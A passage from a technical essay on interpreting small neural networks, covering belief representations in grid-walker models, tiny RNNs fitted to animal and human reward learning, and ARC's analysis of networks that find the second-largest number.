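The 2026 grid-walker experiments separate the two more thoroughly. A walker takes 20 steps on a square grid and has to end where it started, with every such path equally likely. The networks see up to eight steps and predict the next one. The time and the walker's position are all anyone needs to predict the whole future. Predicting just the next step can take less. If $u=x+y$ and $v=x-y$, and $\tau$ steps remain, the probability of a step is

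$$\tfrac14\Big(1-\frac{u}{\tau}\Delta u\Big)\Big(1-\frac{v}{\tau}\Delta v\Big),$$

where $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ are +1 or −1 depending on the direction. At position (2, 0) after eight steps, a step to the left has probability 49/144 and a step to the right 25/144. If the walker is back at the origin, all four directions have probability 1/4, whether 18 steps remain or 12. A network that cared only about the next step could treat those two situations as the same, although a walker with 18 steps left can wander further.

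The transformers stored more information than they needed to predict the next step. Just after the attention layer, linear maps could recover the time and the position divided by the time. This representation was almost the same in networks trained on three versions of the task (one endpoint, two endpoints, and a grid with obstacles). Similarity scores were 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Later layers converted the representation into the next-step prediction for each version.

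Recurrent networks trained on the same walks reached the same optimal loss, but they had no separate stage at which the position could be read off as cleanly. We can work out from a theory of the ideal predictor what information a network must have, but the architecture influences where and in what form that information appears.

### When a fitted picture might not be used

The main objection to these results is that the researcher fits the linear map after training, so the map could produce a picture that the network doesn't use.

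One is that the map does the work. A linear map from $d$ hidden units to a plane can usually put any $d+1$ points wherever the researcher likes. With 64 units, it can turn 65 hidden states into a triangle, a fractal or a drawing of a horse. With two units, it can place only three points freely, so a two-unit network that matches a detailed picture is far stronger evidence. For larger networks there are several standard checks:

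- fit the map on some sequences and measure its error on others
- fit it again with the beliefs shuffled among the sequences, which should fail
- fit it to an untrained network, to see how much of the picture comes from the inputs alone
- fit it to a rival picture, such as the next-letter probabilities

In the grid-walker experiments, the researchers predicted the ideal quantities from the network's activity and also predicted the activity from the ideal quantities. If only the first prediction works, the picture may account for only a small part of what is in the network.

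The other possibility is that the information is present but has no effect on the output. In Machine B from the parity example, the second coordinate holds the parity of the zeros, and a linear map can read it without error on sequences of any length. Held-out tests and shuffled controls would therefore not reveal a problem, even though the output never depends on that coordinate. Palumbo and colleagues warn more generally that successful decoding does not necessarily mean that the decoded feature causes the output.

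Only an intervention can settle this. Flipping machine B's first coordinate in the middle of a sequence changes every later output, while flipping the second changes none of them. For a belief triangle, the corresponding experiment is to move the hidden state from the point for one belief to the point for another, let the network continue, and compare its predictions with those of an ideal predictor that starts from the new belief. The comparison should run for several steps, because the first prediction after the change tests only the readout, while later ones test whether the network updates the new belief correctly.

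Interventions of this kind have worked elsewhere. Researchers found a representation of the board in a transformer trained on Othello moves, and could control the model's predicted moves by changing that representation. Piotrowski and colleagues' work on attention also bears on the objection, because it examines how a network computes the beliefs as well as whether a map can recover them. But a good linear fit establishes only a state match, even when the picture is as distinctive as a fractal.

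## Reading an animal's or a person's strategy from a tiny network

Psychologists who study how animals and people learn from rewards start with a record of choices and outcomes. They want to find the rule that produced the choices, and they have no designed solution to compare it with. Ji-An and colleagues train a tiny network to predict one subject's next choice, mistakes included, rather than to earn rewards. They then read the network's plot as an account of how that subject learns.

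### Fitting a network to one subject

The simplest of the six tasks is reversal learning. A monkey chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. Somewhere in the middle of each block of 80 trials, these probabilities swap without warning. In the two-stage tasks, each option usually leads to one of two intermediate states and occasionally to the other, and the chance of a reward depends on the state reached.

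| Task | Subjects | Units that predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys (and 10 mice) | 2 for the monkeys |
| Two-stage | 4 rats (and 10 mice) | 2 for the rats |
| Two-stage, with transitions that also reverse | 17 mice | 4 |
| Reversal learning with three options | 1,010 people | 5 to 20 |
| Four options whose rewards drift | 918 people | 5 to 20 |
| Original two-stage | 1,961 people | 5 to 20 |

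Before each choice, the network receives the subject's last action, the state it led to and the reward. It outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. The score is the average cross-entropy on the subject's choices. A network that assigned probability 0.7 to the subject's choice scores 0.36 on that trial, and one that assigned 0.5 to each of two options scores 0.69.

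The networks were compared with more than 30 classical models from three families. Model-free reinforcement learning (RL) keeps a value for each action and moves it towards the reward received. Model-based RL keeps values for the intermediate states and calculates the action values from the chances of reaching those states. Bayesian inference keeps a probability that a given option or state is currently the better one. These models have 2 to 10 parameters, far fewer than even a one-unit network, so a network would almost certainly fit its training trials better. Ji-An and colleagues therefore split each animal's trials into ten parts and scored every model on parts not used to fit it.

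Ji-An and colleagues also matched the models by how many numbers change from trial to trial. For instance, they compared a model-free model with two action values to a two-unit network. In these comparisons, the networks outperformed every classical model of the same size in all the animal datasets, and networks of two to four units did the same on the human data. The researchers concede that some of the gains were numerically modest.

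This flexibility requires more data. A network needed 500 to 3,000 trials from a subject before it outperformed the classical models. For one mouse, distillation cut the requirement from 3,000 trials to 350. The people had done only 150 to 200 trials each, so all the human results rely on distillation.

### Reading a one-unit plot

With one hidden unit and two options, the whole state of the model comes down to its current preference, which Ji-An and colleagues measure as

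$$L = \ln\frac{P(\text{option 1})}{P(\text{option 2})}.$$

The plot shows the change in preference, $\Delta L$, against the current preference, $L$. Reversal learning has four possible inputs (either option, rewarded or not), so the plot has four curves. A curve has a fixed point where it crosses zero. The fixed point is stable if the slope there is between −2 and 0, which puts the eigenvalue (1 plus the slope) between −1 and 1.

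The classical models have recognisable plots. Take a model-free model in which the values of the two options are always opposite, with learning rate $\alpha$ and a factor $\beta$ that turns values into preferences. Its update rule works out as

$$\Delta L = \begin{cases} \alpha(2\beta - L) & \text{option 1 rewarded} \\ \alpha(-2\beta - L) & \text{option 2 rewarded} \\ -\alpha L & \text{no reward, either option.} \end{cases}$$

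These are three parallel straight lines, with fixed points at a strong preference for option 1, a strong preference for option 2, and indifference. Surprising rewards change the preference most. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 1.5$, a reward for option 1 adds 1.5 to a preference of −2 but only 0.3 to a preference of 2.

A Bayesian model of the same task has only two curves. If one option is rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, a failure on option 2 gives the same evidence as a reward on option 1, so those two inputs share a curve. A surprising reward has a small effect because one is not enough to overturn a firm belief. Ignoring the chance of a reversal between trials, a reward on option 1 raises the probability that it is the better option from 0.5 to 0.7, but from 0.05 to only 0.11.

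The one-unit network fitted to a monkey looked much more like the model-free model. Failures moved its preference towards indifference, surprising rewards moved it a lot, and a failure on one option did not count as a reward for the other. But it differed in three ways. The curves were bent, so the learning rate depended on the current preference. The two curves for unrewarded choices separated only at extreme preferences, so a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice appeared only there. And the two fixed points for rewarded choices were at unequal distances from zero, which indicates a bias towards one option. Ji-An and colleagues wrote in a 2024 preprint that no published analysis of these tasks had described these features, but in the final article they claim this only of most earlier analyses.

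The same plot can also show that an agent's state holds more than its current preference. Ji-An and colleagues trained a 48-unit LSTM to earn rewards in a two-stage task and plotted its preferences this way. The points lay close to the curves of a Bayesian model, although earlier work had interpreted such agents as using model-based RL. But each preference $L$ came with several values of the change $\Delta L$, which formed parallel lines. If $L$ were the agent's whole state, the same preference and the same input would always produce the same change. The agent's state also held traces of earlier inputs, which distorted its otherwise Bayesian updates.

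### A strategy the classical models had missed

Ji-An and colleagues restrict the readout of two-unit networks as Xiong and colleagues do, so each axis can be read as the value of one option. In the standard model-free model with two values, every arrow is parallel to an axis, because only the chosen option's value changes.

In the network fitted to one monkey, the arrows for unrewarded choices instead led to the diagonal, where the two values are equal. The value of an option that had just failed moved towards the value of the other option, and not towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues call this drift-to-the-other. A program that searches for short formulas turned the plot into a rule:

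$$Q_{\text{chosen}} \leftarrow Q_{\text{chosen}} + \alpha_0\,(Q_{\text{other}} - Q_{\text{chosen}}).$$

The two rules make different predictions about a losing streak. Suppose the two options have values of 0.6 and 0.2, and the subject keeps choosing the first and failing. If each failure moves the first option's value 30% of the way to zero, it falls to 0.42, 0.29, 0.21 and then 0.14, so after four failures the subject prefers the second option. If each failure instead moves it 30% of the way to the second option's value, the gap shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.1 after four failures but never changes sign. Under this rule, failures alone can make the subject indifferent, but it will prefer the second option only after getting a reward from it.

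On unrewarded trials, this rule shrinks the preference by a constant fraction, exactly as the one-variable model does. The second variable matters when a reward comes. In the full rule, a rewarded option's value is multiplied by a constant below 1 and then increased by 1, while the other value falls slightly. Take 0.7 as the constant and ignore the slight fall. From values of (1, 1), a reward opens a gap of 0.7, but from (3, 3) it opens a gap of only 0.1. Before the reward, the subject is indifferent in both states, so its next choice doesn't reveal which one it is in. The average of the two values records how well both options have been doing and determines how much the next reward changes the preference.

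Ji-An and colleagues then added the rule to a model-free model. It predicted the monkey's choices better than a model with ordinary forgetting and nearly as well as the two-unit network. This is better evidence than the plot alone, because the amended model has only a few parameters, so a network's flexibility can't explain its success. A test on new monkeys would be better still, since the idea for the rule came from this monkey.

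### Testing the method on known strategies

Some features of a plot might also come from the fitting rather than the subject. To check, Ji-An and colleagues simulated RL and Bayesian agents in the reversal and two-stage tasks, then fitted networks to the simulated choices as they would to an animal's. The best network predicted the choices about as well as the model that generated them, with the same number of variables. They report that they could identify and reliably recover the strategies, so they trust a one-unit plot to distinguish a model-free monkey from a Bayesian one.

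They added a second check that doesn't depend on reading plots. They trained another network to distinguish choices simulated by the fitted networks from choices simulated by classical models, then ran it on the animals' real choices. This can show which of the two the animal resembles more, but not whether it resembles neither.

Other groups have run similar tests. *Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data* (2025) also recovered known rules from simulated data before fitting networks to mice. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026), Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues could generally tell which of their models had produced a set of simulated choices. They say this worked because the less flexible models couldn't reproduce the behavior of the more flexible ones.

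Recovery tests for tiny networks only show what happens when the subject's strategy is simple enough for the network to represent. If the strategy is more complex, the network will learn whatever part it can represent, and the plot will look just as clean. A one-unit network fitted to the LSTM agent above would have had a single curve for each input, because one unit can't produce more than that, and the parallel lines would have disappeared.

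### Two-unit networks for 641 people

Xiong and colleagues used two-unit plots to compare people. In their Horizon task, people see four instructed plays of two slot machines and then make either one or six choices of their own. The researchers distilled a two-unit network for each person and asked where its state would settle if that person kept playing one machine and kept receiving the same reward. As the reward varies, these fixed points form a line for each machine.

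The angle between these lines shows how a reward from one machine affects the value of the other. The lines are at 90 degrees in a model that updates only the chosen machine's value, and at 180 degrees in a model where one value rises exactly as the other falls. People's networks had a range of angles, including some between these two, which suggests that a reward from one machine lowers the other's value by different amounts in different people. The lines also show how the settled preference depends on the size of the reward. The reward at which the preference is zero acts as a reference point, and rewards above it favour playing the same machine again. Reference points, slopes and curvature all varied from person to person.

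Both measurements come from states that the networks can hardly reach during the task, because a game lasts at most ten trials, the rewards vary, and nobody keeps playing one machine long enough for their preference to settle. The plots mark the states each network passed through, so a reader can see how close those states came to the lines. But Xiong and colleagues don't report how much a person's angle changes when the network is retrained, so it is hard to know how much of the variation reflects differences between people.

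### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who presents such a plot may be claiming that the network predicts the subject's choices, that the plot describes the network, or that the plot describes the subject. Each claim needs different evidence. In the UC San Diego press release *How Do We Reach Decisions*, Mattar makes the last and most ambitious claim, describing the method as "uncovering how decisions are actually made by animals and humans".

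There is strong evidence that tiny networks predict behavior better than classical models. Whether they predict as well as large networks depends on the data. They did for Ji-An and colleagues' animals, but not when *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) fitted several networks to 1,392 people doing the Horizon task. On a scale where 0 is no better than a baseline without predictors, the classical model scored 0.217, a tiny GRU 0.312 and the best large network 0.385. The tiny network closed a little over half of the gap between the classical model and the best large network. The fit was harder than for Xiong and colleagues' networks, because a single tiny network had to cover all 1,392 people, with each person's identity as an extra input.

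Luo and colleagues also found that every model predicted people's first choice less accurately when people had six choices ahead of them instead of one. Average accuracy fell from 81.9% to 75.9%. The researchers conclude that people explore partly at random, but the result shows only that none of these models could predict the extra variation from the recorded choices and rewards. Whether or not that variation is random, a plot can represent it as a probability but can't explain it.

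The plot of a one- or two-unit GRU is complete, so it describes the network almost by construction. The only caveat is that arrows in regions the subject never visited are the network's extrapolation and have not been tested against any of the subject's choices.

It is much harder to establish whether the plot describes the subject, because different mechanisms can produce the same choices. One monkey might keep a running preference, multiplying it by 0.7 after every trial and adding an amount for the latest outcome. Another might remember its last 20 outcomes separately and, before each choice, add them up with weights 1, 0.7, 0.49 and so on. The oldest outcomes carry almost no weight, so the two monkeys would behave almost identically, and a one-unit network fitted to either would give the same plot. That plot would correctly describe how each monkey's choices depend on its past, but would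 be wrong about what the second monkey keeps in memory.

The kind of network can also affect the plot. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025) found that RNNs with different activation functions solved tasks with different circuits, and then behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs. Those networks learned to do tasks rather than imitate subjects, but the same could happen here. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that the GRU's update rule may limit which dynamics a very small network can have. They tried several designs, and removed parts such as the nonlinearity to see which were necessary for prediction. For one-unit networks fitted to animals, they used a version with separate weights for each input because it predicted better. The separate weights also give each curve more freedom in its shape.

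Their best evidence about the subjects themselves comes from the two-stage tasks. When a reward followed a rare transition, networks fitted to several rats and mice became nearly indifferent between the options, whereas the classical models would have favoured one. Animals that showed this effect more strongly did better at the task, with a correlation of 0.62. There is no obvious reason for a fitting artefact to correlate with performance, but a correlation can't show that the animals use the mechanism in the plot.

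Brain recordings would be more direct evidence, and Ji-An and colleagues mention predicting neural activity as a possible next step. *Setting up for failure* (Radmard, 2025) gives some reason for optimism. RNNs trained to reproduce behaviour in full, including its characteristic errors, matched qualitative features of recordings from macaques. RNNs trained to do the task as well as possible, or fitted to only a few measures of behaviour, did not. Other researchers had already reported these features, so the matches were not predictions made in advance.

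### Human memory beyond running values

Eckstein and colleagues provide the most serious evidence against describing people's learning with a few running values. They collected 617,871 choices from 862 people, who picked among four options whose rewards drifted over time. Starting from the best classical RL model, they replaced one part at a time with a neural network and tested each version on people whose choices had not been used to fit it. All versions allowed for a tendency to repeat or avoid recent choices.

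| Model | What it can use to update an option's value | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best classical RL | reward and old value, by a fixed formula | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | reward and old value, by any formula | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | also the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | reward and a separate memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Ordinary RNN | anything | 68.3% |

Guessing would score 25%. Allowing any formula made almost no difference when the model stored only one value per option, but letting it store more helped. In the Memory-ANN, some of the memory tracked the last few rewards, and some tracked the whole history.

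People were more likely to stay with an option whose reward had gone up, whereas a classical model that keeps a running average of each option's rewards predicts the opposite. Suppose an option has just given 70 points. Its running average is higher if it gave 90 the time before than if it gave 50, so the model is more likely to choose it again after the drop from 90.

Ji-An and colleagues also found that modeling people's choices took 5 to 20 units in a very similar four-option task, so this result contradicts their work less directly than it may seem to. They attribute the need for more units to the complexity of the task and to people's richer thinking. The Context-ANN can learn drift-to-the-other, a rule that uses one option's value to update another's, but the RL-ANN can't. Allowing rules of this kind produced more than half of the improvement in the table.

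The findings are a reason not to read too much into a two-unit plot of a person's strategy. In a two-option task, the choice depends only on the difference between the two values, so a two-unit network has only one other direction in which to store anything else. That was enough for the average level in the monkey's rule, but it could not hold recent rewards, older rewards and a history of choices separately.

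However, the network may use part of the extra memory to infer what kind of person it is predicting. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everybody, so a network with enough memory can infer this from a person's early choices, which a network fitted to one person doesn't need to do. Through further analyses, they ruled this out as the full explanation of the Memory-ANN's advantage, but they accept that it may contribute.

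The problem also arises with animals. *Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data* followed mice as they learned a sensory task over several weeks, and found that what a mouse learned from a trial also depended on earlier trials. Ji-An and colleagues warn that their method can undercount an animal's variables if there are too few data or if a variable changes very slowly. An influence that builds up over weeks would be easy to miss for both reasons.

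## The same task with four and sixteen hidden units

ARC's researchers analysed three networks that find the position of the second-largest number. They could read every weight, but their explanations became much less complete as the networks grew.

| Hidden units | Numbers read | Parameters | Accuracy | Hand-built version | Understood by ARC's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | yes |
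| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 units | no |

### Four units and three numbers

The ten-parameter network, which has two hidden units and reads two numbers, has six linear regions. A network with four hidden units that reads three numbers can have up to 110. The first number gives two cases, one for each sign. In each case, every unit switches on or off at one threshold value of the second number. The four thresholds divide the second number's range into five parts, which makes ten regions across the two cases. The third number also has four thresholds, but their order can change within a region. Each of the six pairs of thresholds that changes order adds a part to the usual five, so each region can split into as many as 11. By the same count, a 16-unit network can have up to 4,658 regions after three numbers, with seven more to read.

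ARC doesn't consider checking every region an adequate explanation, even for the four-unit network. Its researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work. A symmetry of the task shows how this can help. The second-largest of three numbers is the middle one, and it stays in the middle if all three change sign, so the answer is position 0 for both (5, 2, 9) and (−5, −2, −9).

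A network's weights can have the same symmetry. Suppose the four units form two pairs, and let $P$ be the operation that swaps the units within each pair. If

$$P W_{hi} = -W_{hi},\qquad P W_{hh} = W_{hh} P,\qquad W_{oh} P = W_{oh},$$

then changing the sign of every input swaps the paired units at every step and leaves the logits as they were. The network is right on a sequence exactly when it is right on the mirror image, so a researcher has to examine only half of the regions.

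Trained weights satisfy conditions like these only roughly, so treating them as exact introduces an error. Suppose a network is right on 99% of the sequences that start with a positive number and on 98% of their mirror images. Someone who computes the first figure and assumes the second is the same will estimate the overall accuracy as 99% instead of 98.5%. Random sampling typically has an error of that size after about 600 sequences, which take about 34,000 multiplications. A symmetry this inexact is worth using only if the resulting estimate takes fewer multiplications than that.

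In notes for ARC, Hilton gives two mechanistic estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and so take different amounts of computation. To rule out a lucky result, ARC added noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many altered networks. The method roughly matched sampling, a much weaker result than for the ten-parameter network, where a few dozen operations did better than sampling with 100,000. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the 32-parameter network too, but is less sure.

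The analysis also led to a better network, which ARC built by hand after correspondence with Michael Sklar. It makes about one mistake for every 150 that the trained network makes. This improvement is good evidence that ARC's researchers had a fair idea of how a network with these components can do the task. It is weaker evidence that they understood the trained network, since a hand-built network can do better by working differently.

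### A running maximum in two units

For the network with 16 units, ARC's researchers stopped counting regions and looked for features, quantities that the hidden state represents. After rescaling the units, they noticed that units 2 and 4 (counting from 0) have no strong connections from the other 14. The pair is almost a separate two-unit network inside the larger one. With its weights rounded, its update rule is

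$$h_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4),\qquad h_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - h_2 - h_4).$$

Write $M_t$ for the largest of 0 and the first $t$ numbers. After $t$ numbers, the two units hold

$$h_2 = M_{t-1},\qquad h_4 = M_t - M_{t-1}.$$

The proof is by induction. At the start both units are 0, and so are both maxima if we also set $M_{-1}$ to 0. Now suppose the formulas hold after $t$ numbers. The two units then add up to $M_t$. The next value of unit 2 is $\mathrm{ReLU}(M_t)$, which is just $M_t$ because a maximum that includes 0 is never negative. For unit 4, the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) = \max(a,b) - b$ gives

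$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - M_t) = \max(x_t, M_t) - M_t = M_{t+1} - M_t,$$

so the formulas hold after $t+1$ numbers too. On the sequence 0.3, 1.1, 0.7:

| Input | Unit 2 (maximum before this input) | Unit 4 (increase) | Sum (maximum so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The pair is nearly isolated, so a plot of these two units is nearly complete, which is unusual for two units out of 16. If the new number is lower than the sum of the two units, the state moves to the horizontal axis and stays where it lands until a higher number arrives. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues 1 and 0, so the axis is a line attractor that stores the maximum. If the new number is higher, both eigenvalues are 0, and the old maximum is gone after two steps.

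This describes the rounded weights, which are only close to the trained weights. If each step multiplied the stored maximum by 0.98, for example, a 2 at the start of the sequence would shrink to about 1.67 after nine more steps. The network could then mistake a later 1.7 for the largest number.

### Maxima that leave one number out

Three more units build on this pair. Again with rounded weights, their update rules are

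$$\begin{aligned} h_6' &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - x),\\ h_7' &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4 - x),\\ h_1' &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4 + h_6 - h_7 - x). \end{aligned}$$

Unit 2 runs one step behind, so it holds the maximum of all the numbers except the latest. When another number $x$ arrives, unit 6 compares $x$ with that maximum. By the same identity as before, unit 6 then holds $m - x$, where $m$ is the largest of 0 and all numbers so far except the one just before $x$. Unit 7 holds the same difference, but its maximum includes every number so far.

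Unit 1 goes back one step further. Before $x$ arrives, $h_6 - h_7$ is the difference between the maximum without the second-newest number and the full maximum. Adding $h_2 + h_4$, the full maximum, leaves only the first of these. After $x$ arrives, unit 1 therefore leaves out the number two places before $x$. For the sequence 0.3, 1.1, 0.7, the final values are:

| Unit | Number left out | Largest of the rest | Value of the unit |
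|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4 |
| 7 | none | 1.1 | 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4 |

The maximum drops only when 1.1 is left out, so 1.1 is the largest number. The maximum is then 0.7, the second-largest number. The position of the second-largest number is harder to find. The sequences 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 4, 1, 2, 0.5 have the same leave-one-out maxima, although the second-largest number is at position 1 in the first and position 2 in the second. A network that uses these maxima needs more information, such as their values at earlier steps. After two numbers, for example, the maximum without the 4 was 2 in the first sequence and 1 in the second.

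ARC extended the pattern to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 hidden units and is right 99% of the time. Part of the remaining error may come from the 0 included in every maximum, which hides the second-largest number when that number is negative. With ten independent normal numbers, the second-largest is negative when at most one number is positive, which has a probability of 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. With three numbers, it is negative half the time, so a network that used these maxima on the three-number task would need some way to handle negative numbers.

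### Why the hand-built network is not a match

The 22-unit network does the same task as the trained network and uses features that ARC found in the trained one, but it barely reaches the lowest level on the scale of matches described earlier. The two networks' accuracies differ by 3.7 percentage points, so they must give different answers on at least 3.7% of sequences.

ARC has also found no counterpart in the design for most of the trained hidden units. It could simplify five of the 16 because most of their incoming weights are close to zero. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected, so there is no obvious set of weights to ignore.

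The formulas for the five units are approximate, and ARC hasn't worked out how large the errors are. The errors matter more for the more complex units. Suppose the running maximum is 2, the latest number was −1, and the number before that was not the maximum. Units 6 and 7 then both hold 3, and their contributions should cancel when the network updates unit 1, leaving the maximum of 2. If the weight from unit 7 is −0.95 instead of −1, the result is 2.15. The second- and third-largest of ten normal numbers are only about 0.35 apart on average, so an error of 0.15 could easily affect the answer.

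For ARC, the basic shortcoming of this partial understanding is that it doesn't give an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. Someone who knew only the five formulas could not deduce that the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 90% or 99%.

### Two analyses by outside readers

Readers who replied to ARC's post took the analysis further. One of them studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8. For each unit $n$, the contribution from the old hidden state closely followed

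$$(W_{hh}h_t)_n \approx a_n(\delta)\,M_t + b_n(\delta)\,\max(S_t, 0),$$

where $M_t$ is the largest number so far, $S_t$ is the second-largest, and $\delta$ is how long ago the largest arrived. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, which means that it accounted for 99.2% of the variance.

ARC's formulas already predict this form for three of the four units. A maximum that leaves out one number equals $M_t$ unless that number is the largest, in which case the maximum equals $S_t$, or 0 if $S_t$ is negative. For units 1 and 6, $a$ should therefore be 1 and $b$ should be 0, except at one value of $\delta$, where they swap. For unit 7, they should never swap. The good fit supports ARC's account of those units, and the main new result concerns unit 8.

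An $R^2$ of 0.992 still leaves a typical error of about 9% of the values' standard deviation. On some subsets of the data the $R^2$ was nearer 0.95, which implies an error of about 22%. The reader called the account far from complete by ARC's standards. It only partly explained how the weights produce the pattern, and did not explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

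Martin Keane studied how the network represents that position. When he set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%. The network's mistakes must therefore involve the other eight numbers, which shouldn't affect the answer. Keane also found that disabling almost any single unit reduced accuracy sharply, so an explanation of only five units leaves out a lot that affects accuracy.

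In his account, the hidden state follows a spiral over the steps, and the readout turns its angle into logits for the positions. This is similar to the two-unit delay networks, where the direction that stored an input rotated as the input aged. But the spiral is the same whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. If the top two numbers are at positions 3 and 7, the network still has to select one of those positions.

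Keane found that the final hidden states in these two cases are very similar but differ by an offset,

$$h_{\text{largest first}} - h_{\text{second-largest first}} \approx f(m) - f(s),$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the positions of the largest and second-largest numbers. The offset is about a quarter the size of the main spiral. It lowers the logit for the largest number's position and raises the one for the second-largest. It also lies in much the same few dimensions as the spiral, and its own main direction nearly coincides with the spiral's second direction (a cosine of 0.92, where 1 would be exact).

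ARC asked whether he could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in the network's activity. ARC thought he seemed to be getting close. ARC's rule against extrapolating from samples also applies to the linear fit for the four units.

Keane then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step after a large number arrives, and found the pattern quite stable. Once the pattern is known, every step is linear, so he could multiply the matrices for the steps after the second of the two large numbers into one. Each placement of the largest and second-largest numbers has its own matrix, which gives 90 cases, far fewer than the number of linear regions.

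The matrices differ greatly between the two orders. When the largest number comes first, their largest eigenvalues have magnitudes from 0.76 to 1.05, so stored signals fade or roughly keep their strength. When the second-largest comes first, the magnitudes range from 1.37 to 2.91, so some signals grow. The effect on the logits is simpler than 16 units would allow. Three directions account for 94% to 98% of the variance when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87% to 93% when the second-largest does.

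This is the most promising of the outside results, because it replaces some of the measured patterns with calculations from the weights. But the calculation covers only sequences with two nonzero numbers, on which the network makes no mistakes. An accuracy estimate based on it alone would be 100%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. Randomly sampling 20 sequences gives an estimate that is about as accurate. A better estimate would have to account for how the other eight numbers disturb the spiral and the offset.

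### Where ARC's challenge stands

ARC has set a public challenge to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy mechanistically, with a squared error no larger than sampling would give for the same amount of computation. One run of the network takes about 2,600 multiplications, so sampling 10,000 sequences takes about 26 million and gives an estimate that is typically off by 0.2 percentage points.

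The method also has to work on more than one network. ARC suggests the noise test it used on the 32-parameter network, with enough noise to change the accuracy significantly. Averaging over networks trained from different seeds is a better test but takes more compute. The features also need checking on more than one network. ARC trained the network it analysed before it standardised its code, and it hasn't analysed the equivalent network in the main collection, though it expects the two to be fairly similar.

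No person or AI system appears to have published a method that met the challenge by early December 2026. ARC said in January that success on this network would be a major research breakthrough. It expects a solution to combine features like the running maximum with the symmetry-based checking that worked for the smaller networks, mostly by algorithm rather than by hand.

The closest progress has come on a different kind of network, wide ones with random weights, where a method that Wu and colleagues published in May 2026 beats sampling. The method is also good at estimating the probability of rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its estimate was sometimes within 30% when the event was 100 times too rare for sampling with similar computation to detect reliably. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts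 out with random weights. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

The method's approximations begin with a normal distribution and the simplest corrections to it, but in a trained network a few complicated corrections can matter much more. In the 432-parameter network, for example, the difference between units 6 and 7 is zero unless the second-newest number is the largest so far. After ten numbers that happens about one time in ten, and the network's handling of the maximum depends on it. A normally distributed value with the same average and spread would almost never be exactly zero.

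ARC proposes to fix this by giving the estimator advice about which corrections to track, and updating that advice throughout training. One of ARC's researchers admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. He thinks good toy examples would help enormously, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

The wider programme depends on finding such explanations automatically. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives a less than 50% chance that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training it. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and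 the organisation is hiring an engineer to automate more of their work.

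## Whether a tiny network's strategy holds for other networks

Researchers rarely study a two-unit network for its own sake. They usually hope that the strategy in its plot is also how other networks do the task. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The plot fixes one description of what the tiny network does.
2. Networks trained from other seeds reach the same solution.
3. Wider networks reach it too.
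4. Therefore, the strategy is how networks solve the task.

Researchers have tested each of the three premises, mostly on networks with somewhat more than two units, and each holds in some cases but not others.

### One plot, several descriptions

The weights of a two-unit network determine every arrow in its state-space plot, so two researchers who plot the same network will draw the same picture, but they may describe it differently. To call the network a two-state machine, for example, a researcher has to divide the plane into regions and treat all the points in each region as one state. The resulting machine can depend on where the researcher draws the borders.

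In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen objected to extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks. One of his examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. If the interval is divided into three equal regions, A, B and C, the states 0.1 and 0.2 are both in A. The rule sends 0.1 to 0.2, which is still in A, but sends 0.2 to 0.4, which is in B. In the extracted machine, whether A leads to A or B therefore appears random, although the rule is deterministic. Smaller regions only postpone the problem, because two states that are 0.001 apart will be 0.128 apart after seven steps. Kolen found the same behaviour in a network with three tanh units. He started it from 1,000 states within a ball of radius 0.01, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole range of states that the network visits.

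His other example is a point that moves around a circle at constant speed. An observer notes at regular intervals whether the point is on the right or the left, and gets runs such as *rrrlll*. A slower point gives longer runs, but the two runs in a turn never differ in length by more than one. Describing the patterns from a large collection of points with different speeds takes a grammar that can match the length of one run to another, which no finite-state machine can do for runs of every length. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, each turn gives three matching runs, and describing them takes an even more powerful kind of grammar, although the points move just as before.

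Kolen's example doesn't quite support his conclusion that observers can assign a single system to very different classes of complexity. The extra complexity comes from pooling many speeds. At a fixed speed, a single point produces at most three different patterns with two regions and at most seven with three, and a finite-state machine can handle any finite list of patterns.

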